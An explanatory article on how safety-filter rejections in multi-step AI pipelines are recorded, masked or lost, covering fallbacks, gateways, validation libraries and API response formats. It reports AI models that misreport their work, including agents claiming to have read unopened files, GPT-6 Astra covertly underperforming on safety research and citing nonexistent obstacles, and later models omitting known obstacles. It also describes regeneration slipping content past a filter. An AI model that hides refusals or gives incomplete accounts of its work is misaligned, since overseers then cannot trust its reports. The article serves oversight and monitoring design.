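# Observability of safety filter rejections in multi-step AI generation pipelines

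## What is a safety filter rejection, and who might need to know of it?

A safety filter, also called a guardrail, is a separate component that checks a generative AI model's inputs or outputs and decides whether to let them through. It is often a small classifier, and sometimes a second language model with its own instructions. A rejection is the filter's decision to block a prompt, a draft or an action. Many filters work inside a pipeline, a chain of software steps that together answer one request, and a pipeline can respond to a rejection by trying again. If the next try succeeds, whoever sent the request may receive an ordinary answer with no trace of the rejection. Observability describes who can still find out that a rejection took place.

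Suppose a company's sales program requests a report on one large customer every Monday. The pipeline fetches the contract, payment history and recent support tickets, a language model drafts the report from them, and a filter checks the draft. One Monday, a ticket contains a threat against a delivery driver. The draft quotes it, and the filter rejects the draft as violent content. The pipeline adds the reason to the prompt and has the model write a new draft, which mentions only a complaint about deliveries. The filter passes this draft, and the program receives the report with the usual success code and no indication that an earlier draft was rejected.

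Nothing has failed in the usual engineering sense, and the report may even be accurate in what it includes. Still, somebody at the company would presumably want to know about the threat, and whoever maintains the filter would want to know that it blocks quotations. The sales program is the caller, the component or person that sends the request and receives the result. An attempt is one round of generating and checking. This request took two attempts, and the caller received the output of only one of them.

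### Where filters sit

An input filter examines the prompt before the model runs. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, built a small pipeline with such a filter around an open language model. The pipeline used Jev, a decision model that returns the probability that a text is harmful. The simplest version blocked every prompt whose probability of being harmful was 0.5 or more.

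An output filter examines what the model has written. A second version of the same pipeline blocked prompts scoring 0.9 or more and let through those below 0.3. It checked the model's answer only for prompts scoring in between, and only if the model had not already declined. The filter checked answers to 79 of 970 prompts and blocked 13. One of the authors read all 13 and judged six safe. The filter received each answer without the prompt, and one of the answers it blocked was about choking an opponent in judo.

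Filters on actions exist because of agents, which are models that carry out a task by issuing commands to other software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that checks a coding agent's riskier commands before they run. If a user asks the agent to clean up old branches of a code repository and it tries to delete the shared remote copies, the filter should stop it. The check has to come first because a deleted branch, unlike a bad draft that the pipeline can discard, may be impossible to restore. The filter sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive rationale cannot sway the decision.

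A pipeline with several models may have gaps between its filters. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the company's toolkit for building agents runs input filters only for the first agent in a chain, output filters only for the agent that produces the final output, and tool filters only on the tools a developer has attached them to. If an agent in the middle of the Monday pipeline summarized the tickets, neither the input filter nor the output filter would check that summary separately.

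### Rejections, refusals and errors

When a caller gets no useful answer, a filter may have rejected something, the model itself may have declined to answer (a refusal), or a technical error may have occurred, such as an overloaded server or a lost connection. It matters which one occurred because the remedies have little in common.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) separated filter blocks from model refusals for AI agents working on biology tasks, including 61 routine analyses adapted from published research. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the attempts at routine tasks, and the model itself declined 4%. Anyone who added the two figures together and concluded that the model was overcautious would have retrained the model, when the filter caused most of the rejections. A filter block also hides what the model would have done with the task.

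Errors can also look like rejections. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) ran 25 models on 600 logic puzzles hidden in stories. Claude Sonnet 5 left 155 puzzles unanswered, all because of filter blocks, while Kimi K3 left 157 unanswered, all because of transport failures between the test program and the model. In the most extreme case, a filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of the 600 puzzles, though the model did very well on the 14 it answered. Eisner argues that a benchmark that scores such blocks as failures is partly measuring the filter.

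Anthropic's programming interface reports a filter's decision as a "refusal", and Wintermute and colleagues call it an "API refusal". Both terms refer to rejections as defined above, because a classifier, not the model, made the decision.

Vendors also differ in how they signal a rejection. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for workplace agents, records three forms. Anthropic's interface returned a "refusal" code with no content, the route to OpenAI's models failed the call with an error message, and Google's Gemini replied with a fixed sentence about its filters. A carelessly written sales program might mistake the first for an empty report, the second for an outage and the third for a very short report. The third mistake is the worst because the program could save the sentence as a report and continue.

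Some interfaces distinguish a safety filter's decision from other failures. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an automatic switch to another model that only a filter's decision can trigger. Rate limit errors and server errors go back to the caller unchanged.

### What comes back after a rejection

Pipelines recover from rejections in a few standard ways. A retry runs the same step again. A regeneration is a retry that produces new content, often with the reason for the rejection added to the prompt, as in the Monday report. A fallback sends the rejected request to a different model. Masking means recovering so that the result looks as if no rejection had occurred. The term has long been used in computer hardware, where spare circuits hide a fault from the rest of the machine.

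A pipeline has good reasons to recover from a rejection and continue. When the filter in Claude Code's auto mode blocks a command, the agent receives the denial with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the block. Anthropic explains that ending the session at every false alarm would make long tasks impractical, whereas a false alarm handled this way usually leads to only one retry. These reasons for recovering don't settle what the pipeline should report to anyone afterwards.

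From the caller's side there are four possible outcomes.

An explicit rejection includes a notice that a filter intervened, but no answer. The notice may name the policy area, as Anthropic's does for cybersecurity and biology, or it may be only an error code. In the Monday case, the program would get no report and could pass the matter to a person.

A marked answer is a usable answer that carries a record of the recovery. When Anthropic's service falls back to another model, the response includes the name of the model that answered, the point of the handoff, the category of the rejection, and a list of every attempt. A marked Monday report would come with a one-line note that the filter had rejected an earlier draft for violence.

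An unmarked answer is what the sales program actually received.

The remaining possibility is that a safeguard weakens the response without notice. Claude Fable 5 did this for some AI research requests when it launched in June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic later agreed to make the safeguard visible.

The distinction between an unmarked answer and a worsened one is less clear than this suggests. Nobody intended to degrade the Monday report, but the regeneration dropped the threat because that was the easiest way past the filter.

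### Who might need the fact

The caller needs information about the rejection to decide what to do with the answer. With it, a program can flag the report for review or check whether the replacement left something out. If the pipeline fell back to a different model, the program can also take into account that this model may be weaker.

The end user, here the sales manager who reads the report, needs to know of a rejection to judge what may be missing and to object when the filter is wrong. In early 2026 OpenAI was diverting requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* asked people to report mistaken diversions through a feedback command, which only people who noticed the diversion could do.

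Rejections cost the pipeline's operator money and can put its access to models at risk. Anthropic bills for rejections in certain categories even when no output has appeared, and every attempt counts against a rate limit. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that OpenAI can suspend a whole organization's access to certain models if suspicious traffic exceeds a threshold, unless the organization labels its requests with an identifier for each end user. Without a record of rejections, the operator would struggle to work out which user was responsible.

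A safety team looks for patterns in rejections. One rejected draft about a delivery driver means little by itself, but forty rejections from one account in an afternoon may mean that somebody is testing the filter's limits. Repeated denials within one session may mean that an agent keeps trying to do something its user would not want. Claude Code's auto mode has to keep count of denials because it stops the agent and turns to the human after three in a row or twenty in a session.

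Outside evaluators need to know when a safety filter has rejected a question because rejections change their results. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that the testing firm Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18% and ranked second when rejected questions were passed to the older Claude Opus 4.8, but it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when each rejection counted as a failure. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them and isn't told about the rejections will get the wrong idea of the model.

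Operators, safety teams, evaluators and auditors can all be overseers, people responsible for watching the system, and they often see something different from what the caller sees. When OpenAI diverted requests to GPT-5.2, the API request logs showed the name of the responding model, and a test version of the command-line client displayed a notice, but the other clients had yet to get theirs. For a few days, a developer reading the logs could see a diversion that a colleague using a client without the notice could not. Claude Code recorded each switch of model in a separate log event and left the answer text unmarked, so evaluators who used it to test Claude Fable 5 had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested.

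In auto mode, the agent sees every denial, but Claude Code need not interrupt the user until denials reach the limit of three or twenty. The other denials stay in the session transcript, where people can read them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that at one company that checked its session transcripts, roughly 10% of those since mid-May 2026 contained a denial.

### Observability, and two measures of a filter

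The term observability comes from control theory, where the engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced it around 1960. A system is observable if an observer can work out its internal state from its outputs alone. If two different internal histories can produce identical outputs, an outside observer cannot tell which one took place.

Software engineers use the word more loosely, for the ability to work out what happened inside a system from what is available outside it. They can also add outputs, which the mathematical definition does not provide for. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* requires the application to emit signals such as logs, metrics and traces. A trace is a linked record of all the steps and attempts that belong to one request. A Monday report that passed on the first attempt could match, word for word, one that passed on the second. The sales program cannot distinguish the two reports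 by their text, but an engineer can quickly do so using the trace.

People keep such records largely to measure the filter's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful cases it blocks, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it blocks. The following counts for Cognetti and Krishnamachari's simple input filter use the benchmarks' own labels for which prompts are harmful.

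| | Blocked by the filter | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 698 | 22 | 720 |
| Safe prompts | 24 | 226 | 250 |

The filter's sensitivity is 698/720, or 96.9%, and its false-positive rate is 24/250, or 9.6%. Of the 22 harmful prompts that got past the filter, the model answered 17 and declined five. Someone who saw only the final outcomes would count 703 unanswered harmful prompts and attribute them all to the filter. The error is small here because only 22 harmful prompts reached the model. It could be much larger with a weaker filter, since the model declined 193 of the 720 when run without one.

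The same arithmetic applies to filters that block actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the filter blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a sensitivity of 89%. Human testers asked to approve the same commands stopped 143. For an earlier version of the filter, Anthropic reports a sensitivity of 83% on only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, and a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real commands.

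Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most rejections can be false alarms if dangerous commands are rare. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, then among 10,000 commands this filter would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five rejections in six would be false alarms. A safety team therefore can't learn much about how much harm anyone attempted from a count of rejections alone, and needs at least a sample of the rejected material.

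## Where in a pipeline does the record of a rejection get lost?

The record of a rejection is most complete inside the filter when it makes the decision. The filter has the text it checked, the rule it applied and often the exact characters that broke the rule. In the Monday pipeline, the filter had the draft, the quoted threat and the violence category, but the sales program, several software layers away, received none of them.

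The record of a rejection can get lost even if no component conceals it, because each layer converts what it receives into the form the next layer accepts. Most software is built to handle either an answer or an error. An answer that arrived after a rejection combines the two, and the usual formats have no place for it. Pipelines arrange their layers in different orders and often skip some, but the losses are easiest to follow from the filter outward.

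### Validation libraries

Many developers attach filters through a validation library, which runs a set of checks, called validators, on a model's output and acts on the result. The developer chooses what action to take when each validator's check fails. *Error and Remediation*, from the open-source library Guardrails AI, lists seven such actions. Six of them, applied to the first Monday draft, would give the sales program the following.

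| Action | What the sales program would receive |
|---|---|
| exception | An error with the failed check's message, and no report |
| refrain | An empty value in place of the report |
| filter | The report minus the field that failed (structured data only) |
| fix | The report with the offending text replaced or removed |
| reask | A new report that passes the check |
| noop | The original report, threat included |

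The seventh, "fix_reask", tries a fix and then a reask if the fixed text still fails.

Guardrails AI's default action when validation fails is "noop", short for "no operation". It gives no protection, but it makes the failure easier to detect than some of the protective actions do. An example in *Use on_fail actions* runs a sentence containing a name and an email address through a validator for personal data. Under "noop", the sentence comes back unchanged and a field called `validation_passed` is false. Under "fix", placeholders replace the name and address, and the field is true. The field describes the text the library returns, so a program that used it to count rejections would miss every successful fix.

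This library's "reask" action regenerates a rejected answer by building a new prompt from the validator's description of the failure and calling the model again, up to a limit. In the documented example, the user asks for a made-up person with an email address, and the personal-data validator rejects the first answer. The second answer passes because it has placeholders instead of a name and email address, so the user doesn't get the made-up person they asked for.

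The example program prints the new answer from the result of the call, but to print the number of reasks it counts the entries in a separate object, `guard.history`. According to Guardrails AI's *History and Logs*, that object has an entry for the first attempt and one for each reask, with the model's raw output, the failed checks, the position of the offending text and the tokens consumed. The first Monday draft would be there in full. The library therefore drops nothing, but a programmer who uses only the validated output never sees the history. The history is also held in the running program's memory, so it is presumably lost when the program ends unless somebody has saved it.

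Even a programmer who opens the history can read the wrong field. A call's `status` depends on whether the final output is valid, so a call that failed once and then recovered counts as a pass. A separate field, `failed_validations`, lists the failures from the whole run. A monitoring script that collected only statuses could report no failures for a week in which the filter rejected a draft every day.

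Guardrails AI advises developers to switch to exceptions as their applications grow more complex, because code can then handle each failed check differently. Exceptions are also the hardest of these actions to overlook, at least until an outer layer catches them. Only exceptions and "noop" work while an answer is streaming to the user, so a streaming application built on this library can't use its masking actions.

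### Regeneration with feedback

Only the party that runs the regeneration loop has to know about a rejection. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) describes a pipeline in which either the server or the client can run this loop. The pipeline scores each output from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions, including safety, privacy and reliability, and sends low-scoring outputs for rewriting. In the server-side mode, a separate safety-tuned model rewrites the text, guided by the evaluation. In the external mode, the pipeline returns the evaluation to the client, which arranges for the original model or another one to rewrite the text. Both modes keep a history of the iterations for audit.

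A client using the external mode always learns that its draft failed and why. In the server-side mode, it could send a request and collect a result without learning about any rejection, though the history would still be available on the server.

Verma and colleagues tested both modes on 426 outputs that had scored below 7, and compared them with plain retries that gave the model no feedback. Each method had up to three tries.

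| Method | Brought above the threshold | Usefulness afterwards (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Server-side rewriting | 96.9% | 3.65 |
| External rewriting | 60.3% | 4.78 |

The usefulness ratings came from another language model, which had given the original outputs 4.70. Server-side rewriting, the mode in which the client least needs to know of a rejection, also moved the text further from the original draft than external rewriting did, which is a problem for someone relying on the Monday report.

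These figures need some discounting because the same evaluation both guided the rewriting and measured its success. Also, only 0.9% of outputs failed on the safety dimension itself, so at most about 40 of the 426 can have been safety failures in the narrow sense. The history would still have been useful, because external rewriting made the output worse in 21 cases, and a client with only the last version couldn't have known that an earlier one was better.

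*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested the same kind of loop on the actions of an agent that operates a desktop computer, with a second model as the filter. Before each action, the filter labels it as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If the filter blocks the action, the agent receives a short explanation and proposes another from the same screen, with up to two retries. If the filter blocks the third proposal too, the run ends as unsuccessful and the test records the final block.

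One task is to clear the YouTube entries from a browser history that also contains visits to other sites. The easiest way is to delete the whole history. If the filter blocks that and the agent then deletes only the YouTube entries, the run counts as a safe success, exactly as if the agent had never tried to delete everything.

Without the filter, the agent completed 28 of 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, 28 runs ended safely, 15 ended unsafely and two ended in a block. The safe total stayed at 28 because the filter turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another that had succeeded without it. The main results include a count of runs that ended in a block but not of blocks from which the agent recovered, so readers can't tell how often the filter stepped in.

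Verma and colleagues found a similar result for agents that use software tools. Checking each tool call in advance, and letting the agent revise its plan after a block, cut the rate of unsafe calls from 10.6% to 7.1%. Task completion barely changed, from 70.2% to 71.3%. This is reassuring for anyone worried that filters interfere with work, but an operator who watches only the completion rate can't tell that the filter is doing anything.

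### Gateways

A gateway is software that sits between a company's applications and the model providers and handles keys, budgets and outages in one place. It is meant to make several providers look like one dependable service, which includes hiding a provider's failures.

LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes three lists of substitute models for this open-source gateway: one for prompts that are too long, one for content-policy violations and one for all other errors. Providers report content-policy violations in different ways, and LiteLLM converts them all to a single error type before it picks the list. At that point, the gateway has the cause of the failure in machine-readable form.

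If a substitute model answers after a rejection, almost no record of the rejection reaches the caller. LiteLLM's *Error Reference* describes a successful fallback as "invisible in the response body", and the response arrives with the normal success code. The gateway also tends to overwrite the model name in the body with the one the client asked for, so the caller often can't use it to detect the fallback.

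The response headers, which are labelled fields sent alongside the body, contain a little more. LiteLLM's *Response Headers* lists one header that counts retries, one that counts fallbacks and one that gives the reason for a fallback. LiteLLM sends the last only when one of its own rate limits caused the fallback. After a safety rejection, the caller can see that one fallback took place but not why, since a crashed server at the provider would produce the same count.

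An operator could get around this by sending content-policy violations to a group of models that no other list uses. Another header names the group that answered, so the group's name would show the cause. Like the headers, the gateway's spend logs don't record the reason for a fallback. They add only a count and the group originally requested. To find the reason, an operator would have to look up the request's identifier in the gateway's other logs or its trace.

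The caller learns far more about the filter when recovery fails than when it succeeds. If the substitute model also fails, LiteLLM returns the first model's error and, by default, adds an account of the fallbacks it tried. With Microsoft's Azure service, the error can include the content filter's detailed breakdown.

Whether the caller sees a rejection can also depend on factors unrelated to safety. Before a fallback, LiteLLM checks whether the caller's key may use the substitute model and whether certain budgets have money left. If every substitute fails at least one of these checks, the caller gets the first model's error. If two employees sent the same prompt, the one who had overspent could learn of the rejection while the other got an ordinary answer. A caller who prefers the error can set `disable_fallbacks` in the request. Anthropic's own fallback, by contrast, includes the category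 of the rejection in the response.

A new response field for attempts would presumably not reach callers until client libraries supported it. Test releases of LiteLLM 1.99 added a similar field, which named the model the router had chosen. LiteLLM's *v1.100.0* announces the field's removal, on the grounds that common client libraries discard fields they don't recognize and the name had never reached callers. The name can now go in the standard `model` field instead.

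Redpanda, a data-infrastructure company, has a gateway that reports blocked requests differently depending on the caller, as described in the company's *Review Blocked Requests*. An agent with a registered identity gets an error with the code `guardrail_intervened`, and the software running the agent records the turn as failed, with the reason in its transcript. A caller without an agent identity gets the block message as if the model had written it. If that caller asked for a streamed answer and the filter blocked the prompt, the gateway streams the message and closes the stream normally.

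This is sensible enough for a person in a chat window, who can read the message. But Redpanda puts a company's own application code, such as the Monday sales program, in the same group. The program would save the block message as that week's report, just as it might mistakenly save Gemini's fixed sentence.

The exception for agents occurs when the filter intervenes partway through a streamed answer. The gateway has already sent a success code and can't change it, so the agent receives the block message in the stream, as other clients do. LiteLLM has the same problem with any failure during a stream. It sends the error as the last item, so a client that checks only the status code will record a truncated answer as a success.

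Overseers can see more of what Redpanda's gateway does than most callers can, but how much they see depends on where the filter runs. The request's trace records every intervention. The audit log also shows whether the gateway denied the request or masked part of the answer, and which filter was responsible, but only if the gateway ran the filter itself. For models on Amazon's Bedrock service, the filter runs inside Bedrock, and the audit log doesn't name it as the reason for a block. Bedrock can also replace personal data in a prompt before the model receives it, in which case the model answers a slightly different prompt from the one the caller sent.

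### Application code

Any record of a rejection that gets through these layers reaches a company's own code as an exception, a header or an odd-looking value, and in each form it can be lost through ordinary programming habits.

Broad exception handlers are probably the most familiar of these habits. When a function fails, it "raises" an exception, which the code that called it can catch and then carry on. A handler that catches every kind of exception keeps the program running but treats all failures alike. The examples in Guardrails AI's guide use such handlers. One wraps the whole model call and prints "input validation failed" for any exception. That is acceptable in a short teaching example, but a dropped connection would produce the same message. It is more dangerous when a handler hides a rejection. Suppose the Monday pipeline had a handler that filled in "no notable tickets" whenever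 the ticket summary failed for any reason. A rejection caused by a threat would then appear in the report as a statement that nothing notable had happened.

LiteLLM classes a content-policy violation as a kind of "bad request", with the same status code as a malformed request, a misspelled model name or an overlong prompt. Even a handler that catches only bad requests, without distinguishing between them, will therefore group safety rejections with programming errors. According to LiteLLM, programs that print only an error's text also lose the headers, including the identifier that links the failure to the gateway's logs. An optional setting copies the identifier into the error itself.

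Rejections can also turn into missing data, as happened in the *RAIL Guard* experiment. Verma and colleagues expected 4,800 outputs and evaluated 4,276. They excluded GPT-5.2's empty or malformed responses for code generation and customer support, which they attributed to the provider's content filtering, along with some outputs that had hit a length limit. As a result, GPT-5.2's failure rate of 17.0% leaves out code generation, the domain in which each of the other three models failed most often. Readers can allow for this because the paper discloses the exclusions, but a routine script that deletes empty rows would have had the same effect without explaining why the data was missing.

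The record can also get lost when an agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, often through a tool call. The main agent sends a request and gets text back, but the steps in between stay in the sub-agent's session. If a sub-agent summarized the support tickets and the filter rejected its first summary, the sub-agent would see the rejection, write a milder summary and return it. The main agent would see only a successful tool call. Telling it to report every rejection wouldn't help, because the rejection never entered its context. A trace that covered both sessions would still connect them, but neither the main agent nor its user normally reads the trace.

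### When the caller is a model

Even if the main agent receives the rejection, the record survives only if the model includes it in its report. Code that drops a field does so every time, and a developer can find the fault by reading the code. But a model may report a rejection in one run and omit it in the next, so developers can learn how often it omits rejections only by testing it.

OpenAI ran tests of this kind for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026. Both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they more often left out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work, according to the system card (OpenAI's technical report on the models' safety), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

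The size of the change is less clear. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) repeats a headline from the news site The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures, but notes that the headline doesn't give the basis of comparison. A doubling from 1% to 2% would matter much less than one from 30% to 60%.

Instructions to the model might help, and they take little effort to add. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes prompts OpenAI suggests to developers for telling the model to state its assumptions, and to stop and ask when something blocks it. Each developer decides whether to use them, so the same model may report obstacles in one product but not in another.

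An obstacle in such a test is not necessarily a safety rejection, so the rates may not carry over to safety filters. A filter's denial comes with an explicit message, which might make a model more likely to mention it. In a regeneration loop, though, the model receives feedback to produce a version without the offending content. If that content was a violent passage, the model could reasonably take the feedback as a reason not to mention the passage again, even in a note.

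Agents also leave things out when nothing has blocked them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, had 12 agents review collections of code or text documents and compared each final report with the transcript of the run. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four-fifths of those, or roughly half of all runs, it didn't tell the user, and often it claimed to have read everything. Runs with such claims missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent had opened every file. Agents that used sub-agents covered more files, but their reports were still misleading.

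These agents skipped files on their own, so the study can't show how they would report a filter's rejection. It does give reason not to rely on an agent's final report as the only record. The same method would be easy to apply to filter rejections, since an overseer with the transcripts could list every rejection and check whether the report mentions it.

A model's own refusal can also go unreported. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra after complaints in late August 2026 that it was quietly underperforming on AI safety research. The model completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when working on safety evaluations, against 16% for evaluations of basic capabilities. OpenAI wants the model to say openly when it won't help, but it sometimes stopped without explanation or cited obstacles that did not exist. In one instance it left a source that described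 violence out of a safety evaluation, much like what happened to the threat in the Monday report.

OpenAI found no evidence that the model was sabotaging the research to deceive anyone. Its engineers suspect that training for safe behavior had accidentally rewarded covert avoidance, and they found a grading tool that scored hidden refusals higher than open ones. If they are right, a model can learn to hide its refusals because doing so earns a better score. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a related problem contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. In tests, the model had failed to disclose accurately what it had and had not done, among other faults.

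### The same loop with and without a history

A program that masks a rejection can be very short. The loop below would be enough to produce the unmarked Monday report.

```
function write_report(request):
    prompt = request
    repeat up to 3 times:
        draft = model(prompt)
        verdict = filter(draft)
        if verdict.passed:
            return draft
        prompt = request + verdict.reason
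    return error("no report available")
```

The filter's decision is stored in the variable `verdict`. Each new attempt overwrites it, and the last decision is lost when the function returns. The reason for a rejection goes into the next prompt but not to the sales program. If all three attempts fail, the program gets an error that could just as easily mean an outage.

The second version keeps a list.

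```
function write_report(request):
    prompt = request
    attempts = empty list
    repeat up to 3 times:
        draft = model(prompt)
        verdict = filter(draft)
        add (model name, verdict.passed, verdict.category) to attempts
        if verdict.passed:
            return (text: draft, attempts: attempts)
        prompt = request + verdict.reason
    return (text: none, attempts: attempts)
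```

For the Monday report, `attempts` would have two entries, a rejection for violence and a pass. The field omits the rejected draft's text, because returning it would give the caller the content the filter blocked. The category is enough for the sales program to attach a note or ask someone to check the tickets.

The additional lines are easy to write, but changing the return value means editing every program that used the old function. Those programs expect plain text, and until someone edits them they will either fail or save the whole structure as a report. A developer can avoid this by returning the text as before and storing the attempts somewhere else. Guardrails AI's history object takes this approach, but it helps only people who know to look there.

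Even with the second version, the sales manager may not find out about the rejection. If the sales program reads `text` but ignores `attempts`, it emails the manager the same unmarked report as before.

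## What do model services tell the caller after a rejection?

A pipeline can pass on only what the model service returns. Services differ in how much they return after a rejection, and they change their formats often, so any description needs a date. Anthropic, for instance, revised its format several times between June and November 2026.

### Rejections with a success code

A web service answers every request with a three-digit status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, codes in the 400s usually mean that something was wrong with the request, and codes in the 500s mean trouble on the server. When one of Anthropic's classifiers rejects a request, the response has the code 200, exactly like an ordinary answer. The caller has to look inside it:

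```
{
  "model": "claude-fable-5",
  "content": [],
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": {
    "category": "general_harms",
    "explanation": "(a sentence for people to read)"
  }
}
```

The `stop_reason` field shows why the output ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists its other values, such as `end_turn` for a finished answer and `max_tokens` for one that reached its length limit. A program that never checks the field would treat this response as an empty answer.

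The reason for the rejection is in `stop_details`. In the version of *Refusals and fallback* from 24 November 2026, Anthropic lists five categories.

| Category | What the classifier suspects | Charged if no output has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with malware, exploits or other cyber harm | No |
| bio | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with building competing AI models | Yes |
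| reasoning_extraction | An attempt to make the model print its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | A breach of the usage policy in some other area | No |

The category identifies a policy area but not the passage that triggered the rejection. In the Monday sales program, the label `general_harms` would show that something had broken a usage rule, but not that a support ticket contained a threat. The category can also be null, which Anthropic describes as a normal and permanent value, so a program shouldn't wait for another value. The wording of the explanation can change without notice, and Anthropic advises developers to display it rather than have software interpret it.

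The last column of the table gives some evidence about the filters' accuracy. According to the *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic resumed charging for early rejections on 24 September 2026, but only in categories where it measures low volumes of false positives. A caller whose request was rejected as `cyber` therefore has somewhat more reason to suspect a false positive than one whose request was rejected as `bio`. This evidence is weak, because a low volume of false positives could also mean that few people send requests of that kind.

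The success code matters most for monitoring, because operators commonly track the share of requests that return an error code and set an alarm for when it rises. Rejections that return a success code don't count toward that share. Suppose the company runs 1,000 account reports in a night, the filter rejects 30 of them, and the server fails on five. The monitor shows an error rate of 0.5%, although 35 reports are missing. If the filter became stricter and rejected 300, the monitor would still show 0.5%. Anthropic warns developers about this and tells them to count rejections as a separate signal.

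Returning a success code is still defensible because the service worked as intended. A server error would also cause many client programs to repeat the call automatically, and sending the same request to the same model usually leads to another rejection.

Anthropic's batch service, which processes many requests together asynchronously, follows the same convention. It lists a rejected item as "succeeded" and puts the refusal code inside that item's result. If the company ran its 1,000 reports as a batch, a program that counted only the result types would count the 30 rejected reports as successes. A program that opens every result can find all the rejections by their refusal codes.

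Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* (version of 23 November 2026) distinguishes three kinds of refusal. A classifier's rejection comes with the refusal code, a request that fails certain input or copyright checks returns an error in the 400s, and a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. An operator can count the first two automatically but has to read or classify the answers to find the third.

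This account conflicts with an older guide that Anthropic published on 9 June, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*. In it, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote that the model's own refusals also have the refusal code, and that the category shows which classifier was responsible. The newer account is probably the one to follow, but a cautious developer might still avoid assuming that every refusal code with a null category came from a classifier.

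### What a fallback response contains

A caller can use the `fallbacks` parameter to have Anthropic pass rejected requests to another model. The caller either lists up to three substitute models or, since 24 July 2026, lets Anthropic choose one based on the category of the rejection. Anthropic doesn't publish that routing for each model, so the caller has to check the response to find out which model answered.

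Suppose the Monday pipeline used Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as its substitute, and the classifier stopped the first draft after 180 tokens, the word fragments in which services measure text. With invented token counts, a shortened response would look like this:

```
{
  "model": "claude-opus-4-8",
  "content": [
    {"type": "fallback",
     "trigger": {"category": "general_harms",
                 "type": "refusal"},
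     "to": {"model": "claude-opus-4-8"},
     "from": {"model": "claude-fable-5"}},
    {"type": "text", "text": "Account report: ..."}
  ],
  "stop_reason": "end_turn",
  "stop_details": null,
  "usage": {
    "input_tokens": 2600,
    "output_tokens": 420,
    "iterations": [
      {"type": "message",
       "model": "claude-fable-5",
       "input_tokens": 2600, "output_tokens": 180},
      {"type": "fallback_message",
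       "model": "claude-opus-4-8",
       "input_tokens": 2600, "output_tokens": 420}
    ]
  }
}
```

The top-level `model` field contains the name of the model that wrote the answer. A program can detect a switch to another model by comparing this field alone with the name of the model it requested.

The `fallback` block marks the point in the content where one model's output ends and another's begins. Its `trigger` contains the category of the rejection. However, many programs collect only the text from a response and inadvertently drop this block. For instance, one example in the June guide joins the text blocks and prints them after the name of the model that answered, with no mention of a rejection.

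In a longer conversation, the caller sends earlier answers back with each new request. Anthropic's service uses the block's position to check the models' reasoning on either side of it, and can reject the whole request if the caller has removed or moved the block. But according to Anthropic's reference page for its Ruby library, the server accepts the returned `trigger` and ignores it, so a program could erase the category without causing an error.

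`usage.iterations` lists every attempt. The totals above it cover only the attempt that produced the answer, so a cost report based on them would omit the rejected draft's 180 tokens, which Anthropic also charges for. That token count is the only record of the draft, because when a classifier interrupts an answer that isn't streaming, the service discards the partial text and the substitute model starts again without it.

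The substitute model also receives no feedback about the rejection. In the original Monday pipeline, the new prompt included the reason for the rejection, which led the model to leave the threat out. Opus 4.8 would get the same prompt as Fable 5 and might well quote the threat, if its own filters allowed it. A fallback may therefore preserve more of the content than a regeneration does, but it uses a weaker model.

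The `stop_reason` in this response is `end_turn`, the value for a normal finish. An operator who followed the advice to count refusal codes and did nothing else would miss the rejections from which the service recovered. To count those, the operator needs either the fallback blocks or the list of attempts.

If every substitute also rejects the request, the caller gets the last model's refusal, with an entry for each attempt. The caller also gets a refusal if the substitute is overloaded or has reached its rate limit. In that case, the `recommended_model` field may name a model to try directly. A caller can therefore see more refusals when substitutes are busy, even if the filter is rejecting no more requests than before.

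### Gaps in the fallback record

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the fallback block listed the two models but not the reason for the switch, so callers learned the rejection category only when a request failed outright. The omission soon became part of the larger dispute over safeguards that users couldn't see. On 10 June, Anthropic promised that any flagged request made through its API would return a reason (Fortune, 2026). The software developer Willison (2026) quoted a fuller version of the statement on his blog, in which Anthropic added that reasons for server-side fallback would follow within days.

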